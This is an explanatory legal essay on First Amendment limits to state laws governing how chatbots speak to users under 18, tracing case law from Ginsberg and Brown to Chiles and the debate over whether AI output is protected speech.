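# Constitutional limits on regulating what AI models say to young users

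## How courts test laws about speech, and what chatbot laws order

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Since 2025, state legislatures have passed laws that tell companies how their chatbots must treat users under 18. Some of these laws bar chatbots from discussing certain subjects, while others require them to disclose that they are machines or refer suicidal users to a crisis line. A behavioral mandate is a legal rule about how an AI system must or must not act or speak toward a user. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, lawmakers in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. Many of the bills single out companion chatbots, which offer humanlike, continuing social interaction,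 though each statute defines the category differently.

Courts decide whether a mandate is constitutional by asking a series of questions that the Supreme Court has developed over more than 80 years, mostly in cases about pamphlets, protests, broadcasts and websites. Much of the argument in a speech case is about which test to apply, because that choice often determines the result.

### Whom the First Amendment restrains, and whose rights count

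The First Amendment limits the government. A developer that chooses to keep its chatbot from discussing self-harm does not violate the Constitution, and users have no free speech claim against the company. If a legislature orders the same thing, the First Amendment applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that government action includes federal, state and local statutes, informal rules and individual prosecutions. It also includes ordering a private party to say something, which is called compelled speech.

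Court-awarded damages can also count as restrictions on speech. If parents win a negligence suit over what a chatbot said, the company must pay damages for those words even though no legislature banned them. Defendants in civil suits can therefore raise the First Amendment as a defense. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) reports that judges in suits over allegedly addictive social media features have accepted that defense for some features and rejected it for others.

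The right at stake may belong to the developer, to the user as a writer of prompts, or to the user as a reader of replies. The developer's claim is the hardest to assess because of how a chatbot produces its replies. A developer trains a large language model, the program behind the chatbot, on a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to follow others. The developer then adjusts the model with further training and guardrails, and usually adds standing instructions that the user never sees. The user's prompt supplies the topic and much of the direction. The model uses all of this to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one partly by chance (a step called sampling), and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. JCOTS points out that even the developer does not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt.

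A developer shapes a model's output without composing it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies make protected expressive choices when they curate feeds of other people's posts, and lawyers dispute how far that reasoning extends to a model's output. Users' claims depend less on that dispute because a teenager who types a question is speaking, and listeners have a right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produced it. Courts reviewing age limits on social media have relied on the platforms' rights, the users' rights, or both.

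### The court's questions

A court first asks whether the law burdens speech. Under the Constitution, speech includes writing, talk, video and video games, along with conduct that plainly communicates something, such as burning a flag in protest. States often argue that their laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) considerably narrowed that argument. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and it defended the ban as a rule about medical treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, sued. Eight of the nine justices held that the state was regulating her speech, regardless of how it labeled the ban.

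The majority recognized two situations in which a law burdens speech only incidentally. Either the speech is bound up with separately unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell contraband, or the law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to any message. The standard example of the second is a ban on outdoor fires, which stops a protester from burning a flag but isn't aimed at the protest. *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, another paper from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the justices have sometimes applied an intermediate standard to incidental burdens and sometimes one close to the most lenient.

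If the law does reach speech, the speech may still fall into one of the historic unprotected categories. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Sexual images of real children are also unprotected, as *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), a North Dakota Legislative Council memorandum for state lawmakers, explains. These categories are narrow. For example, most writing about sex is not obscene, because obscenity must appeal to a prurient interest, depict specified sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value. A state may also keep material that is obscene as to minors from children, though not from adults, but there is no unprotected category for speech that is merely bad for children.

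Courts next ask whether the law applies to speech because of its subject or message, and the answer usually decides the case. A law that does is content-based, and one that burdens speech without regard to subject or message is content-neutral. For example, a limit on the volume of concerts in a park is content-neutral, but a limit on concerts about politics is content-based. Viewpoint discrimination is the most suspect kind of content-based rule because it lets one side of a debate speak and silences the other. Colorado's law discriminated by viewpoint because it let a counselor support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. Orders to speak usually count as content-based too, because they dictate what a person says.

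A law can also become content-based through its definitions. Virginia limited minors' time on social media but exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or commerce, and a trial court applied strict scrutiny because of those exemptions. Courts disagree about laws that cover a service only because people socialize on it. A trial court in Utah found such a definition content-based, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar Florida definition neutral because it described a form of expression rather than a topic. Companion chatbot laws raise the same problem, since a statute that covers a chatbot because of its friendly or romantic conversation but leaves out one that answers billing questions might be classifying products by function or speech by topic.

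The answers so far determine the test.

| Test | When courts use it | What the law must do to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, including most orders to speak | Be the least restrictive means to a compelling public interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws that burden speech | Serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
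| *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny | Limits on commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than that interest requires |
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Relate reasonably to a sufficient state interest, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome |
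| Rational basis review | Laws that burden no protected speech | Have some conceivable rational basis |

Very few laws survive strict scrutiny, and nearly all survive rational basis review. Intermediate scrutiny is where the outcome is hardest to predict.

The two commercial tests are easy to misapply to a product that people pay for. Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that only proposes a transaction or that relates solely to the economic interests of the speaker and audience. An advertisement for a chatbot subscription fits that definition, but a conversation with the chatbot about a dead grandfather does not, just as a novel sold in a shop is not an advertisement. *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, lets the government require a company to state plain facts about its own goods or services. A warning whose science is in dispute may not qualify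 for that review.

Courts also examine how well the law fits its aim. The Supreme Court has called protecting the physical and psychological well-being of minors a compelling interest, so when states lose, it is usually because of weak evidence or poor tailoring. The government must show that the harm is real and not conjectural. A law is overinclusive if it suppresses harmless speech along with the harmful, and underinclusive if it leaves the same harm untouched elsewhere, which may suggest that the state had motives besides protecting children. Under strict scrutiny, a state must also use any less restrictive alternative that would achieve its aim, such as filters that parents can switch on. Under intermediate scrutiny, it may reject a less restrictive alternative as long as the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

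Courts can also strike down a law for being vague, even if its purpose is good. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that annoyed passers-by, because what annoys one person may not annoy another. Judges worry more about vagueness when a law affects speech, because cautious speakers who are unsure what it forbids also avoid speech it allows. A cautious chatbot company can do this on a large scale by making its product refuse anything close to the regulated subject.

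### What a ruling settles

A plaintiff can challenge a statute as applied or on its face. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to stop enforcement in a particular situation. Chiles brought this kind of challenge. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques and objected only to the law's effect on her conversations. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to void the law in general. Outside speech cases, a facial challenger usually has to show that the law is invalid in every application. Speech cases allow an easier route called overbreadth, in which the challenger shows that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. In 2010 the Supreme Court used overbreadth to strike down a ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, because the ban could also apply to hunting videos.

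*Moody* made facial challenges harder to win. The justices sent cases about two social media laws back to the lower courts because none of those courts had worked out everything the laws covered. Someone who brings a facial challenge to a broad chatbot law may likewise have to explain how it affects homework tutors and customer service programs as well as companions. If that challenge fails, another plaintiff can still bring an as-applied challenge.

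Companies usually sue before a law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case continues. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision quoted by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The losing side can then ask for a stay, which suspends the order during an appeal. According to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the factors for a stay are much the same, except that the party seeking it needs a "strong showing" that it will win.

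At this stage, a finding that a law is "likely unconstitutional" is a prediction, usually based on limited evidence. *Supreme Court Decides Lackey v. Stinnie*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the justices said in 2025 that preliminary injunctions do not conclusively resolve a case. Courts can also disagree about the same law. A trial court blocked Florida's ban on social media accounts for children under 14 after finding it likely unconstitutional, but a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit stayed the injunction because it thought the law was likely constitutional.

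A stay that lets a state enforce a law during litigation does not always mean that the law is constitutional. When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a parental consent law this way, Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the challengers would probably win their First Amendment claim but had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

### Six kinds of chatbot mandate

Most chatbot statutes combine several orders, and a court may uphold one and block its neighbor. It helps to sort the orders by what they make a company do:

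- Bans on access keep users below a certain age off a product, or off it without a parent's consent. They cut a minor off from every subject at once, including the harmless ones.
- Age verification makes a company check a user's age by documents, face estimates, account data or similar means. This burdens adults too, since they have to prove their age before they can read or type.
- Forbidden subjects are topics that a chatbot may not raise, discuss or encourage with a minor. A rule of this kind is nearly always content-based on its face.
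- Required statements make the product say something, for example that the user is talking to a machine. They are compelled speech, so the main dispute is whether *Zauderer* review applies.
- Required responses to a crisis oblige a company to notice talk of suicide or self-harm and to react, typically by pointing the user to a hotline. They combine a duty to act with a duty to speak, and what the user has said triggers both.
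- Limits on manner or design govern how a chatbot talks or operates, whatever the topic. They include rules about flattery, claims to have feelings, very long sessions and messages that draw the user back.

JCOTS advises Virginia's legislature to target design features rather than content. It links emotional harm to sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user), humanlike presentation and techniques that prolong a conversation. The advice is sensible legal strategy because courts apply an easier test to content-neutral design rules. But a chatbot's design consists largely of words. A trial court in Arkansas held that replacing a social network's endless feed with a "load more" button would put little, if any, burden on speech, because every post would remain available. Forbidding a chatbot to tell a lonely fifteen-year-old "I missed you" would restrict what it can say, and after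 *Chiles*, calling the ban a design rule will not settle how a court treats it.

### Two invented rules

Suppose a state bars any company from letting its chatbot discuss dieting with a user it knows to be under 18.

Text about calories and meal plans is expression, and no historic exception covers it. The state could argue that it is regulating a hazardous product or an unlicensed health service, but *Chiles* is an obstacle because the rule restricts only words. The state's better argument is that Chiles, unlike a chatbot, is a person, but the teenager would still have a right to receive the answer. The rule is also content-based on its face, because applying it requires checking what the conversation is about. A comparable Texas law required platforms to filter out material that promotes or glorifies self-harm, substance abuse and other listed harms. A federal trial judge called that requirement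 "as content based as it gets" and issued a preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit affirmed on the ground that federal law overrides the state's requirement, and did not reach the free speech question.

A court would then apply strict scrutiny, and the dieting rule fits its purpose badly. Preventing eating disorders is a compelling aim, but the rule also stops a chatbot from warning a girl against starving herself or answering a diabetic boy's questions about sugar, while magazines and videos remain free to promote crash diets. A trial court raised the same objections to an Arkansas law that made social media companies liable for designs that they knew, or should have known, would cause users to develop eating disorders, among other harms. It found the law likely unconstitutional, partly because companies would have to suppress speech that is harmless to most users to protect a susceptible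 few, and partly because the law did not cover similar content in other media. The dieting rule is also vague, because a company could not be sure whether a vegetarian recipe or a question about fasting for Ramadan counts as dieting.

Forbidding only speech that encourages dieting would improve the law's fit, since warnings and medical answers would be lawful again, but it would also restrict only one side of the topic. Colorado's law failed because of the same defect. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote in *Chiles* that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have posed "a different and more difficult question", at least for speech in doctors' and counselors' offices. If other justices agreed and extended the idea to chatbots that give health advice, courts might apply a less demanding test to a ban on the whole topic of dieting, but neither step is assured. Courts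 would probably strike down both versions. A state would do better with a narrower target, such as instructions for concealing an eating disorder, and with evidence that parental controls do not work.

The other rule bars companies from sending chatbot notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. to users they know are under 18.

It resembles a New York law that makes certain platforms turn off notifications to minors during those hours unless a parent consents. California has also restricted notifications at night and during school. Whether the rule burdens expression is a close question. A notification such as "I've been thinking about what you told me" is made of words, but the rule governs only when they arrive. One federal trial court, ruling on injury claims against social media companies, nevertheless held that the First Amendment protects the timing and clustering of notifications about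 the companies' own content, because liability would change when and how much they publish. A careful state would therefore expect to have to justify its rule.

This rule is much easier to justify. It covers a joke, a homework reminder and a declaration of love alike, so it is content-neutral and intermediate scrutiny applies. Children's sleep is an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. The burden is small because the message still arrives at six, and a teenager who is awake at two can open the app and read or write anything. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about a California requirement that minors' accounts start in a private mode, in which only existing contacts can see or answer their posts. It found that the requirement applied regardless of what any post said and was likely constitutional. The state would still need evidence that notifications wake children or keep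 them up. A company might answer that a setting under the parents' control would work as well, but under intermediate scrutiny that argument is not enough by itself to win the case.

Exceptions are the main danger to this rule because each one makes it depend on the content of a message. One legislator may reasonably want to exempt messages that give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, and another may want to exempt study reminders. A court might tolerate the crisis exception because its purpose is so obvious, or might find that the rule passes even strict scrutiny with it. The study exception favors one subject over others for no reason connected with sleep, and it could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny to a rule that would otherwise probably have been upheld.

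## 1968 to 2011: the right of minors to read, watch and play

The exception for material that is obscene as to minors dates from 1968. In October 1965, Sam Ginsberg twice sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy at his stationery shop on Long Island. New York made it a crime to knowingly sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". Pictures met that definition if they appealed mainly to minors' prurient, shameful or morbid interest, offended adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for minors. The magazines were not obscene for adults, and Ginsberg could lawfully have sold them to a 17-year-old. He argued that a citizen's freedom to read about sex cannot depend on age.

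In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for selling a minor magazines that were not obscene for adults. Justice Brennan reasoned that a state may define obscenity by its appeal to the audience that receives it, so a magazine that is protected speech when sold to an adult can lose that protection when sold to a child. He wrote that parents are entitled to laws that help them raise their children, and that this law still let them buy the magazines for a child. He also found that the state has its own interest in children's welfare.

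Because obscenity is unprotected, New York did not have to prove that the magazines did any harm. Its law could stand as long as the legislature's belief in the harm was not irrational. New York won even though Brennan thought it very doubtful that this belief expressed "an accepted scientific fact" and cited commentators who agreed that research had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link. A state therefore has a much easier case if it can fit its law into the obscenity category.

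Justice Stewart agreed with the result, but his reasoning could apply more broadly. He wrote that the freedom to choose what to read requires the capacity to choose, and that a state may decide that children lack this capacity "in some precisely delineated areas".

The next year the court ruled on what children themselves may say. In December 1965 Mary Beth Tinker, who was 13, her brother John, 15, and Christopher Eckhardt, 16, wore black armbands to school in Des Moines, Iowa, to protest the Vietnam War. The principals had heard of the plan and banned armbands, and the schools suspended all three. In *Tinker v. Des Moines Independent Community School District* (1969), the court held that schools may restrict students' expression if it would substantially disrupt schoolwork or invade other students' rights, but that a general fear of trouble is not enough. Few of the district's 18,000 students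 had worn armbands, and there was no evidence that they had disrupted a class. The principals had also singled out one opinion, since the same schools allowed campaign buttons and even the Iron Cross.

In Tinker v. Des Moines (1969), Justice Fortas wrote that students are "persons" under the Constitution and that schools may not treat them as "closed-circuit recipients" of only what the state chooses to tell them. The case supports a teenager's claim to be a speaker when typing to a chatbot. A legislature regulating that conversation at home also lacks a school's usual reason for limiting speech, the need to keep classes running.

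In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled on a restriction that went beyond the *Ginsberg* category. Jacksonville, Florida, prohibited drive-in theaters from showing bare breasts, buttocks or pubic areas on any screen visible from a public place. Richard Erznoznik, a theater manager, was charged for showing the R-rated film *Class of '74*. The city defended its ordinance as a protection for unwilling passers-by and children, and late in the case it added traffic safety as a justification.

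The court rejected all three defenses. Justice Powell accepted that a city may control what young people see more strictly than what adults see. But this ordinance banned pictures of a baby's buttocks, a war victim's body and bathers on a beach, and nudity must be in some way erotic to be obscene, even for minors. He wrote that the government may not suppress speech solely to protect the young from ideas or images that legislators consider unsuitable, unless the speech is obscene as to minors or falls under another recognized exception. He added in a footnote that minors' rights are not as extensive as adults' and that a minor's age matters in judging the capacity to choose. The footnote could matter for chatbot laws, many of which apply the same rule to six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds.

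### Why parental filters counted against the government

The internet made the problem harder because a website operator, unlike a shopkeeper, could not see who was reading. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send minors "indecent" messages online or to make "patently offensive" ones available to them. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). According to a summary by the Media Coalition, Justice Stevens considered the provisions content-based blanket restrictions on protected speech. People posting in public could not know whether a minor was reading, so the only safe course was to write as if one always were. Stevens pointed out that the act could have made it a crime for a parent to email birth control information to a 17-year-old at college.

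LexPlug's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, a brief for law students, lists the facts that mattered to the choice of remedy. Requiring a credit card or an adult ID would have shut out many adults, and noncommercial speakers could not afford the checks. Parental control software was also becoming widely available.

Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, agreed with most of the ruling but would have upheld the ban on indecent messages where the sender knows that every recipient is a minor. No other justice joined them, but their view applies far better to a private conversation between a chatbot and a user whose age the company knows than to a public website.

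The court developed the argument from parental controls in a case about cable television. Operators scrambled sex channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through, a fault known as signal bleed. Congress responded with two provisions in a 1996 law. Section 504 required operators to fully block any channel at a customer's request. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, Section 505 required operators either to fully scramble channels devoted mainly to sex or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

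In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000), five justices held that section 505 was unconstitutional because section 504, if properly publicized, could achieve the same aim with less restriction. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked for blocking, which the government treated as evidence that the voluntary system had failed. Justice Kennedy replied that parents might not have known they could ask, or might not have had a problem with signal bleed. The government had to prove which explanation was right and had not done so.

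Congress had meanwhile passed a narrower internet law, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. It applied only to commercial websites, used a definition of "harmful to minors" modeled on *Ginsberg*, and gave a defense to sites that checked age by credit card or similar means. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the court voted 5–4 to keep a preliminary injunction against the act. Kennedy thought filters were probably less restrictive than the act and might well work better. They could block foreign sites, which American prosecutors could not easily reach, and they let adults read without identifying themselves. He conceded that filters missed some pornography and blocked some harmless pages, but said the government had not shown that they were less effective than criminal penalties. The act never took effect.

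The argument depends on where each measure operates. A criminal law makes the speaker withdraw the material or check every visitor, so it affects people the government has no reason to protect. A filter works only in the homes of parents who install it, so adults keep their access to the material, as do children whose parents have no objection.

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Ashcroft*, objected that filters were already on the market when Congress acted, yet children were still finding pornography. He considered filters part of the existing situation rather than an alternative to legislation, since doing nothing is always less restrictive than doing something. The majority answered that Congress could promote filters and encourage their use. That answer is reasonable if parents don't know about a tool, but weaker if they know about it and can't manage it.

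For sexual material, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* greatly weakened the argument that filters are a less restrictive alternative when it applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas age-check law in 2025. The argument is still available wherever strict scrutiny applies, including to most bans on what a chatbot may discuss. But the filters the Court considered in 2004 sort pages that are already published, while a chatbot writes its reply only after the child asks for it. Parents depend heavily on controls that the developer builds, so a state could plausibly argue that requiring developers to build them is the less restrictive measure.

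### California's ban on selling violent games

The restrictions on children's viewing in these cases all concerned nudity or sex. In 2005 California tried to apply the *Ginsberg* approach to violence. It prohibited the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, required an "18" label on the package and set a fine of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, if they also met three conditions adapted from obscenity law. The game had to appeal to a deviant or morbid interest of minors, be patently offensive by community standards of what suits minors, and lack serious value for them.

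Game companies sued before the law took effect, and the lower courts blocked it permanently. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), although only four other justices joined Justice Scalia's opinion. California had conceded that video games are speech. Scalia explained that they qualify because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

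On the main question, Scalia concluded that California could not treat violent games the way New York had treated Ginsberg's magazines. A year earlier, in the animal cruelty case, the court had refused to let legislatures create categories of unprotected speech by weighing the speech's value against its harm to society. A state must show that a restriction belongs to a long tradition, and obscenity covers only sexual conduct. *Ginsberg* had adjusted the boundary of that existing category for a younger audience, whereas California wanted a new category that would apply only to speech directed at children.

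Scalia found no American tradition of restricting children's access to depictions of violence. He cited the queen in *Snow White*, who dances to death in red-hot slippers, Hansel and Gretel, who bake their captor in an oven, and the Homer and *Lord of the Flies* that high-school students read. He did find a history of alarm about children's entertainment. Critics had blamed dime novels for juvenile crime, then films, radio dramas and comic books, and one psychiatrist told a Senate committee that even Superman comics damaged children's ethical development.

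California replied that games are different because the player takes part in the violence and determines how it ends. Scalia noted that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been determining the plot since at least 1969. He considered the player's participation a difference of degree. He quoted Judge Richard Posner, who had written in a similar case that all literature is interactive and that good literature makes readers identify with characters and quarrel with them.

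Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It asked the court to accept the legislature's prediction, based on competing studies, that such a link existed, as the justices had done with a legislative prediction in a 1994 cable television case. Scalia refused because that case concerned a content-neutral rule under intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that a state restricting content bears the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

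Nearly all of the studies, most of them by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues, reported correlations, so they could not show that games made anyone aggressive. Most also had admitted flaws in method. The effects were tiny. Children made louder noises in the minutes after a violent game than after a nonviolent one, and in one experiment people who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that television violence produced effects of about the same size, and that researchers had found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons and even with a picture of a gun.

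If a cartoon has the same effect as a game, a law that restricts only games is underinclusive, and Scalia thought this alone was enough to defeat it. The law also let a parent, aunt or uncle give the child any game, which seemed an odd way to treat a serious danger. As a law to help parents, it was overinclusive because it also applied to children whose parents didn't mind. The industry's voluntary age ratings already helped parents who objected. The Federal Trade Commission had found that about 20 percent of under-17s could still buy games rated for mature players, but Scalia answered that the state had no compelling interest in closing every remaining gap.

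The science was unsettled in both *Ginsberg* and *Brown*, but New York won and California lost because the Court resolved the doubt in favor of the state in the first case and against it in the second. The Court treated the doubt differently because the cases involved different categories of speech, not because the research differed in quality.

### Alito, Thomas and Breyer

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was vague. He reasoned that centuries of obscenity law have produced some shared norms about sexual material, but Americans have no comparable agreement about which violence appeals to a "deviant" interest. California's law also did not distinguish small children from adolescents close to 18. He would have ruled only on vagueness, leaving legislatures free to try again with a better law.

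In the rest of his opinion, Alito criticized the majority's confidence. He wrote that judges should try to understand a new technology, allow for effects that may appear only with time, and not assume that it is fundamentally the same as something familiar. He compared a reader of *Crime and Punishment* with a player who gives the killer his own face, decides whether to strike, swings the ax himself and hears the victim cry out. He thought the two experiences would differ for most people. He added that a book can offer only a very limited number of plots, and that the game developers' own association had described games as "far more concretely interactive" than literature. Scalia replied that if Alito was unsure whether games differed in a way that mattered, California had not met its burden.

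Justice Thomas dissented, concluding from a survey of child-rearing from the Puritans to the early republic that the founding generation gave parents complete authority over their children. He reasoned that the freedom of speech, as people then understood it, included no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. He considered California's law valid in most cases because a child could still get any game with a parent's help. Scalia answered that a state might enforce a prohibition that a parent has actually made, for example by requiring concert promoters to turn away particular children, but could not require parental consent in advance for everything a child hears. He wrote that Thomas's theory would let a state make it a crime to admit a teenager to a political rally or a church without a parent's permission.

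Justice Breyer applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed. He considered the burden modest because the law only stopped minors from buying a game alone and did not stop anyone from playing it. Games teach by repetition and reward, which is why the military uses them to train soldiers, and he thought they could also teach harmful lessons. He cited studies that followed children over time, randomized experiments, and statements by medical and psychological associations that interactive violence might do more harm than passive viewing. Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right, and would have deferred to the professional associations and the legislature. The majority thought this admission showed that the state had not proved its case.

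Breyer also pointed out an anomaly in *Brown* that remains unresolved. A state may forbid selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but it may not forbid selling him a game in which he binds, tortures and kills a woman, unless she is also topless.

### How *Brown* applies to chatbots

In *Brown*, the Court refused to create a category of speech that is unprotected only for children. That refusal is the most useful part of the decision for a company challenging a ban on a named subject, because a law against discussing self-harm or dieting with minors has the same structure as the California law the Court struck down. Restrictions on sexual role-play are easier for states to defend. *Ginsberg* applies if a chatbot's replies are obscene as to minors, and the New York statute upheld in that case covered detailed written accounts as well as pictures.

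Companies can also quote Scalia on interactivity, but his analogy fits chatbots less well than it fit games. An author wrote every page of a choose-your-own-adventure book, and a studio designed what each player could do. A companion chatbot composes its reply for one child, from what that child has just confided, and no employee reads it first. Alito's warning therefore applies more strongly to chatbots than it did to the games of 2011. A judge can use this difference to distinguish *Brown* without rejecting it. But the difference does not automatically help the state, since a teenager's conversation with a chatbot is at least as expressive as playing a video game.

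The standard of proof will probably matter most. To defend a content-based rule, a state would need evidence that chatbots cause harm, that the harm is more than slight, and that it differs from what children already encounter in other media. Alito worried that such evidence might be impossible to get. Researchers could hardly assign depressed teenagers at random to a companion that might encourage self-harm. But the majority faulted the studies it had and did not rule out that better ones could succeed. Its standard also applies only under strict scrutiny, so a state defending a content-neutral limit, such as one on late-night notifications, can rely on reasonable predictions, which California could not do.

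Parental consent creates a dilemma for legislators. If a chatbot law lets parents opt out, a challenger can argue that the state does not really believe chatbots are dangerous, as Scalia argued about a video game law that let children have violent games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved. Without an opt-out, the law overrides parents who see no danger. Breyer answered that a default rule with a parental exception serves the state's interests in both supporting parents and protecting children, and is not fatally underinclusive. Thomas would go further and uphold most laws that require a parent's consent before a company speaks to a child, but no other justice joined his opinion.

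These separate opinions still matter because of the court's current membership. When the justices decided *Chiles* in 2026, Sotomayor and Kagan were the only members of the *Brown* majority still serving, while Roberts, Alito and Thomas remained. But that count gives a state only limited support, because Roberts wrote the animal cruelty decision on which Scalia relied. His preference for a narrower ruling in *Brown* is therefore no sign that he would accept a new category of unprotected speech for children.

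## 2003 to 2024: is text produced by a machine anyone's speech?

California conceded in *Brown* that video games are speech, but a state defending a chatbot law has no reason to concede the same about a model's output, which no person wrote. When families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, lawyers on both sides could draw on two decades of argument, much of it about search engines, over whether a computer program's results are anyone's speech.

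### Search results and prescription records

Google's PageRank scored web pages from 0 to 10, based largely on how many other pages linked to them. Search King, an Oklahoma company, arranged advertising on highly ranked sites and charged according to their scores. After its own score dropped in 2002, it sued Google for interfering with its contracts, alleging that Google had lowered the score on purpose. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal trial judge dismissed the suit. She reasoned that the First Amendment protected a PageRank because it was an opinion about a site's significance that nobody could prove false.

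In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New Yorkers who promoted democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their work out of its American results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed that suit too. He compared Baidu to a newspaper editor deciding which stories to run. He applied the comparison even though an algorithm did the sorting, because people had written the algorithm and built their judgments of relevance into it.

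These rulings help chatbot developers less than they seem to. In both cases the plaintiffs themselves alleged that people had deliberately chosen to demote one company or exclude one political view. Furman said he did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects every search result, and neither judge had to consider output that nobody had planned.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned information that a computer had merely compiled. Unless the doctor consented, Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of a doctor's prescriptions for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them for that purpose. The state argued that the records were a commodity. Justice Kennedy, writing for six justices, replied that creating and disseminating information is speech, and that facts are "the beginning point" for much of the speech that matters most. But he said only that there was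 a strong argument for treating the records themselves as speech. The Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it. The case also involved people speaking to people, since sales representatives used the records to decide what to tell doctors. *Sorrell* is therefore good authority that data can be speech, but it doesn't settle whether a sentence can be speech if nobody decided to say it.

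Scholars disagreed about how far such rulings should extend. In 2013 Stuart Benjamin argued that an algorithm's results are its creators' speech if those results transmit a substantive message, such as the view that links are a sign of quality. Tim Wu replied in *Machine Speech* (2013) that courts had long distinguished works of expression, such as books and films, from tools that carry or process information, such as telephones. He classed search engines as tools. As Salib put it in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), their creators mostly want them to do something rather than say something.

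Toni Massaro and Helen Norton went further in *Siri-ously?* (2016) and asked whether an advanced AI could have speech rights of its own. They found surprisingly little in existing law to rule it out. Corporations already have such rights, and a machine's words can inform listeners and add to public debate. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) traces their position to speech's value to listeners and the wish to limit government suppression of it.

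Salib replied that all of this is true of Belgians, who have no First Amendment rights while in Belgium. Animals have none either, and in 1983 the Eleventh Circuit observed that a talking cat is not a person protected by the Bill of Rights. Almost everyone now accepts that AI systems have no constitutional rights under current law, so a company challenging a chatbot law has to find a person whose rights the law violates.

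The person whose free speech rights cover a chatbot's output might be the developer, the user who writes the prompt, or the user who reads the reply. A state can also argue that there is no such person because the chatbot is simply a product. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, reported that scholars were still divided over whether to protect output at least through users' rights.

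### The developer as publisher

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI developer to someone who founds a newspaper to report the news reliably. A publisher hires reporters and sets procedures, while a developer chooses training data, writes algorithms and uses human feedback to correct the results. The three see no reason for the law to treat the developer's methods differently.

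The claim that a model's output is the company's own speech would give companies the most protection against laws about minors. A company could object on the basis of its own rights, whatever rights children have. Banning a subject would restrict the company's speech, and requiring a notice would force it to deliver the government's message.

Volokh and colleagues make the claim cautiously, though. They admit that it may imply too much protection, because companies also influence what they publish through hiring and budgets, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those decisions. They also admit that a developer's employees often haven't written or seen the text a model produces.

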